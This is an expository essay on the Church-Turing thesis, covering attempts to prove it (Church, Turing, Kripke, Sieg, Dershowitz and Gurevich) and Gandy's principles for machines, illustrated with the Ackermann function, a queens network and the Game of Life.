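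The brain then needs only a finite number of states, which fits what is known about networks of nerve cells. A network of n units, each with k levels of activity, has at most kⁿ states, so ten units that are either on or off have at most 1,024. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who published a mathematical model of such networks in 1943, stated that a network can compute what a Turing machine can if it also has a tape, scanners and a way to move. Wells attributes the full power of a Turing machine to the person and her surroundings together.

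Placing the tape outside the head gives a simple explanation of why a trained clerk can multiply two twenty-digit numbers on paper, while very few people can do it in their heads. A psychologist who places the tape inside the head has to add that it is short or unreliable. But people also plan journeys and recite poems with their eyes shut, and Wells has to explain this without an internal tape. He tries to in his last chapter, using a Turing machine that can describe itself.

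The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins reached a similar conclusion in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), after watching navigation teams on a US Navy ship work out the ship's position with charts, instruments and spoken bearings. He argued that Turing's model describes a person together with her tools and symbols, and that cognitive scientists had mistaken the whole system for the mind of one individual.

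Wells's and Hutchins's accounts are the more faithful readings of Turing's 1936 paper. Their faithfulness to it is not evidence about how the brain works, since Turing was analyzing a clerk with paper rather than the brain. A psychologist may still propose that there is a tape in the head, but would need experimental evidence for it.

### A prodigy, a coin and new symbols

Suppose a prodigy can look at a formula and immediately say whether it is provable. She is always right but cannot explain how she does it. If she is really working through steps very fast, she is an ordinary human computer and Turing's analysis applies to her. If there are no steps, she has no instructions to pass on and relies on the kind of insight that the definition excludes, which puts her in the same position as Smarty Pants. Her gift would then be extraordinary evidence about what humans can do, but it would not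 refute the Church-Turing thesis, because nobody else could use it to decide formulas by rule.

Suppose a clerk's instructions are to toss a coin for each square and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. There are far more infinite sequences of 0s and 1s than there are Turing machines, so if she went on forever, her sequence would almost certainly not be Turing-computable. But another clerk with the same instructions would write a different sequence, so the instructions are not a method for calculating any particular one. Sieg's determinacy condition excludes this clerk because her instructions and the symbols in front of her don't determine what she writes next.

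Tossing a coin may also save the clerk time on questions that have definite answers, but it doesn't let her answer any question that a Turing machine cannot. Suppose her answer to every question of some kind is right with a probability of more than one half. A Turing machine can find the right answer by trying every possible run of tosses. If she always tosses three times, there are eight runs, and if six of them end in "yes", the answer is yes. If some runs take longer, the machine tries longer and longer runs until those ending in one answer make up more than half of the total probability.

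The clerk who invents new symbols is harder to classify, because the classification depends on how she invents them. Often she does so by following her instructions. Someone solving equations, for example, might call the unknowns x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, for as many as she needs. These are strings of old symbols, and she reads a long one figure by figure, as she would a long theorem number.

She might instead draw a completely new shape each time. If the finest detail she can make out in a square is a ten-by-ten grid of cells, each inked or blank, she has 2¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 10³⁰. That is more than she could use in practice, but an idealised clerk with unlimited time would run out. She would then have to spread each new sign over several squares, so each would again be a string of old symbols.

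She also has to know what to do when she meets one of her new signs again. If a general rule in her instructions covers this, a Turing machine can apply the rule to the corresponding strings. If she decides what each sign means as she goes along, without a rule, she is like Gödel's developing mind, and a colleague who took over her papers and original instructions would not know how to continue.

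## Whether the Church-Turing thesis can be proved

The prodigy, the clerk with a coin and the clerk who invents symbols are not counterexamples to the Church-Turing thesis, but that does not prove it. Kleene, who first called it a thesis, thought that nobody could prove it because the notion of effective calculability is too vague, and he collected evidence for it instead. Other logicians, among them Gandy, Elliott Mendelson and Saul Kripke, have held that a proof is possible or that Turing had already given one.

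### Evidence from examples

Every function anyone has checked that people can calculate by rule has turned out to be Turing-computable. Turing began the checking in *On Computable Numbers* (1936), where he showed that the limit of a sequence of computable numbers is computable if a machine can work out how far along the sequence to go for any given accuracy. For example, π is the limit of 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), and the error is always smaller than the next term, so 2,000 terms give π to within a thousandth. Kleene added that every known way of building new calculable functions from old ones has a counterpart for Turing machines. For instance, if a person can do one calculation and then a second on the result, a machine can do the same.

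This evidence covers only the methods that people have thought of so far. Gandy warned that some genius might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation", and something similar had already happened on a smaller scale. In 1923 the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions, which start from adding 1 and work out each value from the value before. Addition is repeated adding of 1, multiplication is repeated addition, and powers are repeated multiplication. For some time logicians thought that this class contained every function a person could calculate. Then in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described one that it leaves out. A later, simpler version of his function has three rules:

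- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

A clerk can apply these rules without insight. To find A(1, 1), she uses the third rule to get A(0, A(1, 0)), the second to replace A(1, 0) with A(0, 1), which is 2, and the first to get A(0, 2) = 3. But the values soon become enormous. A(2, n) is 2n + 3, A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, so it isn't primitive recursive.

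A general method also produces calculable functions that are not primitive recursive. Number all the definitions of primitive recursive functions, and let g(n) be 1 more than the value of the nth function at n. A person can calculate g by rule, yet g differs from every function on the list. The method doesn't work for Turing machines. Let g(n) now be 1 more than the result of the nth machine on input n. Some machine k computes g. If machine k finished on input k, g(k) would be 1 more than itself, so the machine never finishes on that input and g has no value there. Listing only the machines that always finish would avoid this, but no Turing machine can produce such a list. *Is There a "Hilbert Thesis"?* (Kahle 2019) discusses an argument for the thesis based on this failure. The argument shows that this method can't produce a counterexample to the thesis, though someone might still find another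 method that does.

### Agreement among definitions

Lambda-definability, recursiveness and Turing's machines all define the same class of functions. So do the definitions that logicians have proposed since, such as Post's later string-rewriting systems, the algorithms of the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, and register machines, which add and subtract 1 in numbered stores. Gödel was impressed that computability, unlike provability and definability, doesn't depend on the formal language used.

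The logician Georg Kreisel was not persuaded by the agreement between definitions. He asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" If several definitions are equivalent and one is too narrow, they all are. This happens with the primitive recursive functions, which do not include every computable function. They can be defined by a restricted form of recursion, or as the functions that a program can compute if each of its loops repeats a number of times fixed before the loop starts. Someone who knew only these two definitions might have taken their agreement as a sign that they covered every computable function.

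Agreement among the definitions protects against a mistake peculiar to one of them. If Turing's tape had been too restrictive, it would be a strange coincidence for Church's equations to be too restrictive in the same way. But agreement can't protect against an assumption they all share, and they all describe step-by-step work on finite expressions by fixed rules. This restriction is harmless for human computers, because an effective method is work of that kind, but it needs a justification when applied to machines. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1980 that these definitions form a "large zoo" of equivalent ways to describe the largest class of machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this arguably a fallacy, because the definitions were attempts to analyse effective methods. Experience with programming languages provides some evidence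 about machines, but only about digital ones that run programs.

### Kalmár's doubt and Mendelson's replies

The Hungarian logician László Kalmár questioned the thesis in 1959. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, quote him as calling a function effectively calculable if people can find each of its values in finitely many steps. He allowed steps of any kind, and the method could differ from one value to the next.

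Turing's printing problem is to determine whether a given machine ever prints a 0. One person could run the machine and watch for a 0 while another looks for a proof, by any correct means, that it never prints one. If one of them always eventually succeeds, people can solve the problem for every machine, which no Turing machine can do.

Mendelson replied to Kalmár in 1963. Kalmár's instruction to "look for a proof by any correct means" is not exact. If it refers to a fixed list of axioms and rules, a Turing machine can do the search, but for some machines that never print a 0, the list will yield no proof of that fact. If mathematicians may add to the list whenever they think of something new, the search takes insight. Kalmár may have described how mathematicians solve problems over the centuries, but not an effective method.

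Kalmár also believed that effective calculability should never get an exact definition, because what the concept covers keeps changing as mathematics develops. If he was right, no one could prove the thesis. Mendelson argued in 1990 that vagueness does not prevent proof. Everyone accepts that a person can calculate any recursive function, and he considered the simple argument for this as clear a proof as any in mathematics, although it uses the informal notion of calculability. He also thought the supposedly exact notion of a recursive function is no more exact than calculability, because mathematicians define functions in terms of sets, and the concept of a set is no clearer than that of a function.

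Smith gives another example, the textbook theorem that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive. Its proof uses the recipe for g, which relies on the informal idea of what a person can calculate. Proofs about informal notions are therefore possible, and Smith thinks the real question is whether anyone has an equally compelling argument for the Church-Turing thesis.

### Church's step-by-step argument

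Church's argument that every calculable function is recursive treats calculating a value as proving an equation. Suppose some system of logic has, for every number m, a theorem of the form F(m) = n. A person can then calculate F(m) by writing out proofs in a fixed order until one ends with such an equation. Church required that the axioms be finite in number or form an endless list, and that each rule of the logic be an effectively calculable operation, since otherwise the logic would be useless. He then interpreted the condition on the rules to mean that each rule is recursive.

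Sieg calls the gap in that interpretation the stumbling block. Suppose a logic had a rule that allowed one to write down "machine k never prints a 0" whenever this is true. The rule would settle in one step questions that no general method can settle. Church's requirement excludes this rule only if nobody can apply it effectively. To be sure of that, one has to know that every effective operation on formulas is recursive, which is the thesis again, applied to single steps. Sieg calls the reasoning "semi-circular". The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this is too harsh, because Church didn't appeal to the thesis here. He gave examples of logics with recursive rules but no compelling reason why all other logics must have recursive rules too.

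Church's argument therefore shows that if single steps are recursive, whole calculations are too. This is useful to someone who has a separate reason to believe that single steps are recursive, as Turing did in argument I. In November 1935 Church told Kleene that Gödel regarded the proposal to define effective calculability by lambda-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory".

### Turing's argument II

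Turing avoided the gap by choosing one particular logic, Hilbert's version of first-order logic. Its rules are explicit, so he could design a machine that writes out all the logic's provable formulas one after another, without having to assume that the rules are mechanical.

He then gave a second definition, under which a sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if it has a consistent set of first-order axioms from which one can prove, for each n, whether the nth digit is 0 or 1. For the sequence 0 1 0 1…, the axioms could state that the first digit is 0, that a 1 follows every 0, and that a 0 follows every 1, together with some basic facts about whole numbers. To find the third digit, a machine writes down two formulas, one stating that the axioms imply a 1 in third place and the other that they imply a 0. It then produces the provable formulas in turn and compares each with these two. It must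 eventually produce the second formula, at which point it prints 0 and goes on to the fourth digit.

Any sequence that meets the new definition is therefore Turing-computable. Turing also stated the converse, which can be proved by describing his machines in first-order logic. He offered this equivalence in case readers found the new definition more natural than the old one.

In argument II, Turing doesn't mention eyesight, memory or states of mind, so the argument applies equally to a person and a machine. But it applies only if first-order axioms can express the method, and Turing doesn't show, in this argument or in argument III, that they can express every effective method.

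### Kripke's proof

Kripke tried to turn argument II into a proof of the thesis. Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, complained that logicians had come to rely too much on Turing's paper as the justification for the thesis. Some even credited Turing with a theorem about what humans can compute in a routine way, and Kripke found it hard to see how this could meet modern standards of rigour. His own argument, which he published in full in 2013, goes as follows:

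1. A computation is a deduction. The instructions and the input are its premises, and the result follows from them.
2. A first-order language with a sign for identity can express the premises and every step. Kripke calls this "Hilbert's thesis".
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if a conclusion follows from first-order premises, there is a formal proof of it.
4. A Turing machine can go through all the formal proofs, as in argument II, until it finds the one that gives the result.

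When the clerk adds 478 and 256, the premises are the two numbers, the sums of single digits, and the rule for carrying, and the conclusion is 734.

The third step is a theorem, and so is the fourth for any fixed first-order premises. The first step is hard to deny for human computers, because if the result did not follow from the instructions and the input, two careful clerks could reach different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this is true of carrying out any instructions, including ones that no human computer could follow. The proof only needs the premise to be true of computations, so the objection does not harm it, but something else has to exclude the instructions that humans cannot follow.

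Kripke's proof depends on its second premise, the claim that an effective method never needs more than first-order logic. The instruction "write 1 if machine k never prints a 0" shows why. Second-order logic, which can also make statements about all sets of things, can describe the whole numbers so exactly that the right answer always follows from the description. But second-order logic has no complete system of formal proof, so the third step fails. First-order logic has a complete system, but whichever true axioms a person lists by rule, the right answer for some machines doesn't follow from them.

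The evidence for that claim consists of the inductive argument and the argument from agreement, now applied to proof instead of calculation. Jon Barwise, who introduced the name "Hilbert's thesis" in 1977 at Martin Davis's suggestion, appealed to the experience that logicians can express all of classical mathematics in first-order logic. A textbook by George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey adds that various systems of formal proof turned out to be equivalent. Kahle doubts that the systems were independent of one another. He also doubts that the thesis deserves Hilbert's name, because Hilbert and Ackermann's textbook argued for going beyond first-order logic.

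Still, Kripke needs less than Barwise claimed. He remarked that for his purpose the thesis could be restricted to the steps of a computation, which makes it much more plausible. First-order logic cannot express "after some finite number of steps" in general, which limits its use in parts of algebra. But a calculation that has ended took a definite number of steps, and a proof can go through them one by one.

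The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that the argument is circular. The argument requires a logic whose proofs a Turing machine can check, and someone who doubts the Church-Turing thesis may suspect that people could check proofs in a stronger logic by some other effective method. Strictly speaking, this casts doubt on the second premise but does not make the argument circular. But Rabin was right that doubts about the premise and doubts about the thesis go together. He said he would be equally surprised by a machine stronger than Turing's and by a computation that first-order logic cannot express.

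Kripke also applied his proof to machines. He asked his audience to think of a machine as a program, and said that he doesn't regard what it does as computation if its steps do not follow from the program or cannot be expressed in first-order logic. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it limits the result to machines that work out the consequences of a program. The result would not cover a device that got its digits by measuring some physical quantity.

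### Proofs from axioms

Another approach, which Gödel suggested to Church, probably in 1934, is to write down the generally accepted properties of effective calculability as axioms and see what follows. Joseph Shoenfield still thought in 1993 that this might lead to a proof, though "despite strenuous efforts" nobody had found one.

Sieg took his axioms from Turing's argument I. He represents each stage of a calculation as a finite structure built from sets, and assumes that the human computer can recognise only finitely many kinds of part. At every stage there is exactly one largest part of a recognisable kind. A fixed operation determines what replaces it, and everything else stays the same. When a clerk adds a column, the part is the column together with the carried digit, and the rest of the sheet does not change. Sieg proves that any system satisfying these axioms computes only Turing-computable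 functions.

Dershowitz and Gurevich wanted axioms that don't depend on one way of representing a calculation. They have four postulates:

1. An algorithm goes from state to state in separate steps, and each state determines the next.
2. The states are structures in the logician's sense, meaning a collection of objects with operations on them, and only the pattern matters, not which objects they are.
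3. A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step requires searching an unlimited part of the state.
4. At the start, only operations that are undeniably computable are available.

The second postulate allows a geometrical drawing, for example, to count as a state without being encoded as a string, and it leaves out details that make no difference, such as the thickness of the paper. The first three postulates are general enough to cover algorithms on complex numbers with infinite precision, and even an algorithm that looks up answers to the printing problem supplied at the start. The fourth postulate rules out the lookup. For functions of whole numbers, it allows only basic arithmetic at the start, and Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that the algorithm can then compute only recursive functions.

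Their full treatment also covers algorithms that use other objects, such as graphs. For these they require that the objects can be coded as numbers in a way that makes the starting operations recursive. Boker and Dershowitz concede that this involves "a measure of circularity", because recursiveness appears in the assumptions as well as the conclusion. A version they had published in 2005 avoids this circularity. Its starting state has only finite data, apart from a domain in which repeated use of a few basic operations builds each object in exactly one way, as adding 1 builds the whole numbers from 0. They later showed that the two versions give the same notion of effectiveness.

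Critics reply that such proofs only replace one unproved thesis with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Dershowitz and Gurevich's theorem does not mention effective calculability. To derive Church's thesis from it, one must also accept that the postulates correctly describe effective calculation, and nobody has proved that. Defenders answer that every proof starts from unproved principles, such as the axioms of set theory.

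The defenders are right that having axioms is not a fault, but it is unclear whether the axioms are more evident than the thesis. Sieg's axioms restate argument I and are about as evident as it is. Boker and Dershowitz observe that people who doubt Turing's argument tend to doubt Sieg's too. Dershowitz and Gurevich's postulates answer their own doubt about Turing, since they don't require everything to be a string. But their third postulate is a claim about the limits of a single step, and a critic who wonders whether Turing set those limits correctly can ask the same about the postulate.

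Boker and Dershowitz also distinguish two theses that share a name. The first concerns what a person can compute systematically with only pencil and paper, and the second concerns what a person can compute with the help of any physical device. In both, a human must be able to supply the input and understand the output. Sieg's axioms for the human computer and the 2008 postulates support the first thesis. The second needs premises about physics, which Gandy tried to supply in his analysis of machines.

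### Between a theorem and a definition

Turing did not think he had proved his thesis, and his 1936 remark about appeals to intuition applied to argument II as well. In 1954 he discussed a closely related statement, that for every systematic method there is a corresponding substitution puzzle, in which a player changes rows of symbols by fixed replacement rules. He wrote that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", because its status is "something between a theorem and a definition".

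In a manuscript on the same subject, Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" with the word "vegetable". People understand "vegetable" well enough in ordinary life, but they have difficulty saying whether rhubarb, coal or a virus is one. An ordinary understanding of "systematic method" is likewise not enough to prove that no systematic method exists for a problem, because the proof has to cover every possible method.

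In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) call the thesis an unusually successful explication, which fits Turing's remark. Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one that keeps its ordinary use and serves theory better. By contrast, they find no equally compelling definition of feasible computation, the kind people can carry out in practice. Specialists in some fields consider even reading the whole input infeasible, while most others assume it can be done.

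An explication can be more or less suitable, but the thesis could be false, which a pure definition can't be. If someone wrote instructions by which any clerk could solve the printing problem, logicians would give up the thesis rather than use Turing's definition to deny that the clerk was calculating. They made a similar change after Ackermann, when they stopped identifying the calculable functions with the primitive recursive ones.

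## Gandy's separate analysis of machines

Turing's argument depends on a human computer changing only a small part of the page at each step. Machines do not have to work this way. In his 1980 paper *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms*, Gandy wrote that, practical limits aside, one can conceive of a machine that "prints an arbitrary number of symbols simultaneously" (quoted in Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computation*). Section 9 of "On Computable Numbers" gives no reason to think that everything such a machine calculates is Turing-computable, so Gandy tried to supply a separate argument for machines.

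### A network that places queens

Shagrir gives the example of a neural network for the n-queens problem, which is to place n queens on a board of n × n squares so that no queen attacks another. The network has a node for every square, with the value 1 if the square holds a queen and 0 if it does not. Each connection from one node to another has a fixed number, called a weight. For an ordinary chessboard, where n = 8, there are 64 nodes and 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. To find a node's next value, the network multiplies the present value of every node by the corresponding weight and adds the products. All the nodes can change at once, and after finitely many steps the network arrives at a solution.

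A single board causes no difficulty for Turing, because he allowed a person to take in any fixed number of squares at a glance, and 64 is a fixed number. But the same design works for boards of every size. A board for 100 queens has 10,000 nodes, each of which depends on all the others. A large enough board exceeds any fixed limit on how much a single change may depend on, so the network breaks Turing's boundedness condition. It also breaks the locality condition, because any number of nodes can change together.

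A Turing machine can still do what the network does, as long as the weights are whole numbers or fractions. For the ordinary board, it does the 4,096 multiplications of one step one at a time, adds up the products for each node, and writes down the 64 new values before starting the next step. But this works only because multiplication and addition are known to be Turing-computable. To establish a limit on all machines, someone would have to show that every machine's steps are computable, including those of machines nobody has designed yet.

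### Thesis M

Gandy wanted to defend a claim he called Thesis M: "What can be calculated by a machine is computable", where "computable" means Turing-computable. He thought much of Turing's reasoning applies equally to people and machines, but that at some "crucial steps" Turing relied on the fact that a human being is doing the calculation.

Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak note in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (2018) that Gandy called "machine" a "fairly nebulous term". He had in mind something like the surviving parts of Babbage's Analytical Engine in the Science Museum in London or, in a phrase that Ladha and colleagues quote, a "glorious contraption of gleaming brass and polished mahogany". His argument covers only what he called discrete deterministic mechanical devices. A discrete device works in separate steps, and a deterministic one always does the same thing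 if it starts in the same state. For a device to count as mechanical, Gandy assumed that there is a smallest size for its parts and that no effect can travel through it faster than light.

Gandy's argument has the same structure as Turing's. Thesis P is the claim that every discrete deterministic mechanical device satisfies four principles. A theorem states that any device satisfying these principles can calculate only what is Turing-computable. If both are right, Thesis M holds for this class of machines.

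### The four principles

Gandy's exact statements of the principles use a good deal of set theory. In plain words, they are roughly as follows:

1. **Form of description.** Each state of the machine is a finite arrangement of parts, which may themselves have parts, down to certain basic ones. A fixed rule determines the next state from the present one.
2. **Limitation of hierarchy.** There is a fixed limit on how many levels of parts within parts a state can have.
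3. **Unique reassembly.** Every state consists of pieces of limited size and of finitely many kinds, and these pieces fit together in only one way.
4. **Local causation.** Each piece of the next state depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size in the present state.

None of these principles limits the total number of parts, or how many of them change at once.

Ladha and colleagues trace the first three principles to the minimum size of parts, since only finitely many distinguishable structures can then fit into a given region. The fourth, which Gandy considered the most important, needs both physical assumptions. Suppose a machine makes one step every nanosecond. Light travels about 30 centimetres in that time, so nothing further away can affect a given part during the step. If the smallest parts are cubes one millimetre wide, about 113 million of them fit into a ball with a radius of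 30 centimetres. This neighbourhood is very large, but its size would stay the same if the machine were a thousand times bigger.

Without local causation, the theorem would fail. A device that reacted in a single step to a whole row of strokes, however long, could react differently to every length. Its reactions could then solve the printing problem, for example by lighting a lamp after n strokes exactly when the nth Turing machine prints a 0. The clerk who has a separate state of mind for every number raises the same difficulty. Turing excluded her by appealing to human limitations, and Gandy excluded the device by appealing to the speed of light.

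### The theorem

The proof relies on there being only finitely many kinds of neighbourhood, because each has a limited size and consists of finitely many kinds of piece. A finite table can therefore specify what each kind of neighbourhood produces. A Turing machine takes the neighbourhoods in the present state one at a time, looks up each in the table, and writes down the resulting piece. It then joins the pieces, which may overlap. By the third principle there is only one way to fit them together, so the machine ends up with the right next state. It repeats this for every step of the device.

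Gandy therefore derived the computability of a machine's steps from limits on the machine, rather than assuming it, just as Turing had argued from limits on a person. Turing's human computer is a special case of Gandy's analysis, in which only a single limited part changes at each step. Copeland and Shagrir stress that the theorem goes well beyond the textbook proof that one Turing machine can do the work of several. That proof covers a fixed number of machines, whereas a device that satisfies Gandy's principles can have any number of working parts, and several of them may print on the same stretch of tape.

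### The Game of Life

In *An abstract model for parallel computations*, a paper of 1999 in which they simplified Gandy's proof, Sieg and Byrnes report that Gandy's guiding example was the Game of Life. The mathematician John Conway invented this game, and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, described how to play it with flat counters on a large board. Each square, or cell, is either on or off, and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Two rules determine the next generation:

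- A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it goes off.
- A cell that is off goes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it stays off.

All the cells follow these rules at the same moment. Suppose only three cells are on, next to each other in a horizontal row. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it turns off. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they turn on. The row is now vertical, and in the next generation it becomes horizontal again. Players call this pattern a blinker.

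In the Game of Life, four cells change whenever a blinker turns. On a board with a thousand blinkers, far enough apart not to affect one another, 4,000 cells change at once. The board can be any size, so the number of cells that can change in one step has no limit, which breaks Turing's conditions.

But it satisfies all of Gandy's principles. A state is a finite arrangement of cells, and the rules determine the next state. Copeland and colleagues point out that a list of pairs of cells can describe any position, so there are few levels of parts within parts. Only a few kinds of pair are needed, such as "on, off" or "on, on", and they fit together in only one way to make the board. A cell's next value depends only on that cell and its eight neighbours. These nine cells have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, so a table with 512 rows covers every case.

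To calculate one generation, a Turing machine can store the smallest rectangle that contains all the cells that are on, with a border of cells that are off around it. Cells outside the border cannot go on in the next generation, because none of their neighbours is on. For a single blinker, the rectangle with its border has three rows of five cells. The machine keeps the rows one after another on its tape, with markers between them. It takes the 15 cells in order, finds the neighbours of each, looks up the pattern in the table, and writes the new value in a second copy of the rectangle further along the tape:

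| Row | Old copy | Neighbours that are on | New copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 2 3 2 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Middle | 0 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 2 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Bottom | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 2 3 2 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The machine needs the second copy because all the cells are supposed to change at the same time. If it overwrote the old values as it went along, the third cell in the top row would turn on first. The fourth cell would then have three neighbours on instead of two, and would turn on by mistake. Once the second copy is complete, the machine can erase the first and begin the next generation.

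The Turing machine takes much longer to simulate a thousand blinkers than one, although the game updates them all in a single step. The extra time doesn't affect what the machine can calculate. Given an unlimited board, the game can calculate anything a Turing machine can, because some patterns of hundreds of thousands of cells behave like small universal machines. Gardner notes that people can also play the game with pencil and graph paper.

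### Machines that the principles leave out

Gandy excluded analogue machines from the start. An analogue machine represents numbers by quantities that vary continuously, such as a voltage or the angle of a shaft, so it does not have finitely many kinds of part. He returned to the subject in a 1993 manuscript, from which Copeland and Shagrir publish extracts. Suppose someone wants to know which of the first thousand Turing machines eventually halt. If they know an upper bound on the number of steps taken by any of those that halt, they can run all thousand machines for that many steps, and those still running will never halt. Gandy claimed that nobody could design an analogue machine that gives the correct answer for all thousand without already knowing such a bound. He did not think he could prove this without severe restrictions on what counts as an analogue machine, and he offered it as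 a challenge to anyone who disagreed.

Gandy also admitted that local causation does not hold for machines that obey Newton's mechanics, which sets no upper limit on speed. If someone pushes one end of a perfectly rigid rod, the other end moves immediately, however long the rod is. He said he was sorry about this, and left it to others to find a principle that would cover such machines. The exception matters little for real machines, because there are no perfectly rigid rods, but it shows that Thesis M, if true, depends on facts about physics and not only on logic.

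Gurevich (2012), in *Foundational Analyses of Computation*, objects that local causation does not hold for all parallel algorithms either. The queens network breaks it, and so does a much simpler circuit that checks in one step whether all n of its inputs are 1. Gandy himself mentioned Markov's algorithms, in which a single step may search a string of any length for a certain word. A Turing machine can easily simulate each of these. So a machine can break local causation and still calculate only Turing-computable functions, which means the principle is stricter than it needs to be.

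Gandy could have replied that nobody can build the queens network or Gurevich's circuit for every n with steps that always take the same time. As the device grows, signals have further to travel, and a single step on paper becomes a series of smaller ones in the hardware. Shagrir agrees that the network is not physically possible in this sense. But Gurevich points out that Gandy also wanted his descriptions to apply to "merely notional devices", in which signals need not take time to travel.

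Gurevich's other objection is that Gandy considered only synchronous machines, in which all the parts take their steps together. In many computer systems today, each part works at its own pace. If the order in which the parts act doesn't affect the result, a Turing machine can get that result by following any one order. Otherwise the result depends on the timing. Copeland and Shagrir imagine two machines that share a tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. The delays are such that the first machine prints a 1, then the second prints a 0 if Turing machine number 1 halts, then they do the same for Turing machine number 2, and so on. If machines 1 and 3 halt and machine 2 doesn't, the tape begins 1 0 1 1 0. No Turing machine can produce the whole sequence.

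This pair of machines is discrete and not random, so it is a counterexample to Gandy's claim as he worded it. But the delays already contain all the information about halting. Copeland and Shagrir suppose a universe in which the delays have this pattern, without suggesting that ours is like that. The example shows that Gandy needed a further assumption about time, but it gives no reason to think that any real asynchronous machine can calculate more than a Turing machine.

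Gurevich, in *On Semantics-to-Syntax Analyses of Algorithms*, excuses the omission because asynchronous and quantum computation had not been developed when Gandy wrote. According to *On Quantum Programming Languages* (2024), Arrighi and Dowek have since proposed principles for quantum systems that correspond to Gandy's. Gurevich credits Gandy with the first such analysis of a large class of machine computations, but doubts that a final one is possible, because engineers keep inventing new kinds of machine.

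### What a Gandy machine is

Sieg described Gandy's account of machines as no less general and convincing than Turing's account of people. Shagrir disagrees, partly because he finds it unclear which machines Gandy meant. He considers three possibilities.

By "machine", Gandy may have meant any physical device that is discrete and deterministic. If so, a device that Shagrir devised with the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky would be a counterexample to his conclusion. It uses the effects of general relativity to complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Gandy's proof assumes that a finished calculation has taken finitely many steps, but neither of his physical assumptions guarantees this.

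Or Gandy may have meant only physical devices that finish in finitely many steps. Shagrir thinks this reading is perhaps closer to Gandy's intention, since the proof requires it, and it makes the conclusion more likely to be true. But Gandy should then have included the restriction in his principles.

Sieg treats a Gandy machine as a mathematical object defined by the four principles. A physical device that doesn't satisfy them is not a Gandy machine, so it can't be a counterexample to the theorem. Objections about physics therefore don't affect the theorem, but Thesis P also becomes unnecessary. Someone who wants to apply the theorem to a real machine still has to show that the machine satisfies the principles.

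The queens network is not a Gandy machine in any of these senses, although computer scientists would count it as a finite machine. Shagrir therefore concludes that Gandy analysed an important class of finite machines but not all of them. Sieg claims too much in comparing Gandy with Turing. An argument about what one human computer can see and remember applies to the others because they are so alike. Machines vary much more, and Gandy's principles describe only some of them, even if those include most of the discrete machines anyone could build.

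### How "effective computation" came to include machines

According to Shagrir, computer scientists now apply the term "effective computation" to a broad class of finite machines. Roughly, such a machine goes through finitely many steps, its states consist of finitely many parts of finitely many kinds, and each step combines a limited number of kinds of basic operation. The queens network qualifies because multiplication and addition are enough for all its steps.

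Part of his evidence that the meaning has changed since 1936 comes from textbook passages that don't treat the human computer as the standard. In 1979 John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman called the Turing machine "the accepted formalization of an effective procedure", and in the next sentence discussed whether it matches "our intuitive notion of a computer". In 1981 Harry Lewis and Christos Papadimitriou identified algorithms with Turing machines on the grounds that such automata seem to capture the essential features of real computing machines. In the 1989 edition of their textbook, Boolos and Jeffrey stated the thesis in terms of what "men or machines" could compute.

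Shagrir also observes that logicians generally regard Turing's analysis of a person calculating as the best argument for the thesis, but computer science textbooks largely omit it. Textbook writers usually argue instead that the various definitions agree and that nobody has found a counterexample. Shagrir attributes this to the change in the thesis's meaning. Turing's analysis does not cover machines like the queens network, so textbook writers can't use it to support a thesis about all finite machines and have to use weaker arguments.

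The quotations alone would not establish a change of meaning, since a writer may say "computer" without considering whether a machine could do more than a clerk. The missing argument is better evidence, but it could be missing simply because Turing's analysis is long and philosophical, and students can learn about automata without it. Shagrir is probably right that computer scientists now use the term for machines. His claim is only about what the term means, and he accepts that it may still apply to the same functions as before. It will if every function that a finite machine can compute is Turing-computable.

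The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the thesis in modern textbooks as broader than the original and perhaps less secure. The broader thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate what any algorithmic system will do, even if it cannot carry out the system's basic steps. For example, it cannot change every cell of a parallel system at once, but it can calculate how the cells will change. Computer scientists continue to widen the meaning of "algorithm", which now covers procedures based on enzymes and on the growth of slime mould.

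### Newell's inference and the maximality thesis

In 1980, the year of Gandy's paper, Newell inferred a limit on machines from the agreement among definitions of computability. He took Church's thesis to be the claim that machines have a most general form, which fixes the functions they can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the definitions that agree are about what people can calculate by rule. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about the limits of human calculation, but it does not show what machines can compute.

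The terminology makes the inference easy to overlook. Logicians use "mechanical" as another word for "effective", so the answer to whether a machine could carry out a procedure that is not mechanical seems obviously to be no. Copeland thinks this is one reason people have rarely asked the question. Similarly, Boolos and Jeffrey wrote in 1974 that certain functions are "uncomputable by any past, present, or future real machine". If "uncomputable" means that there is no effective method for finding the values, this is true but implies little about machines. A casual reader will take it to mean that no machine could ever produce the values, a much stronger claim that the theorems of 1936 do not establish.

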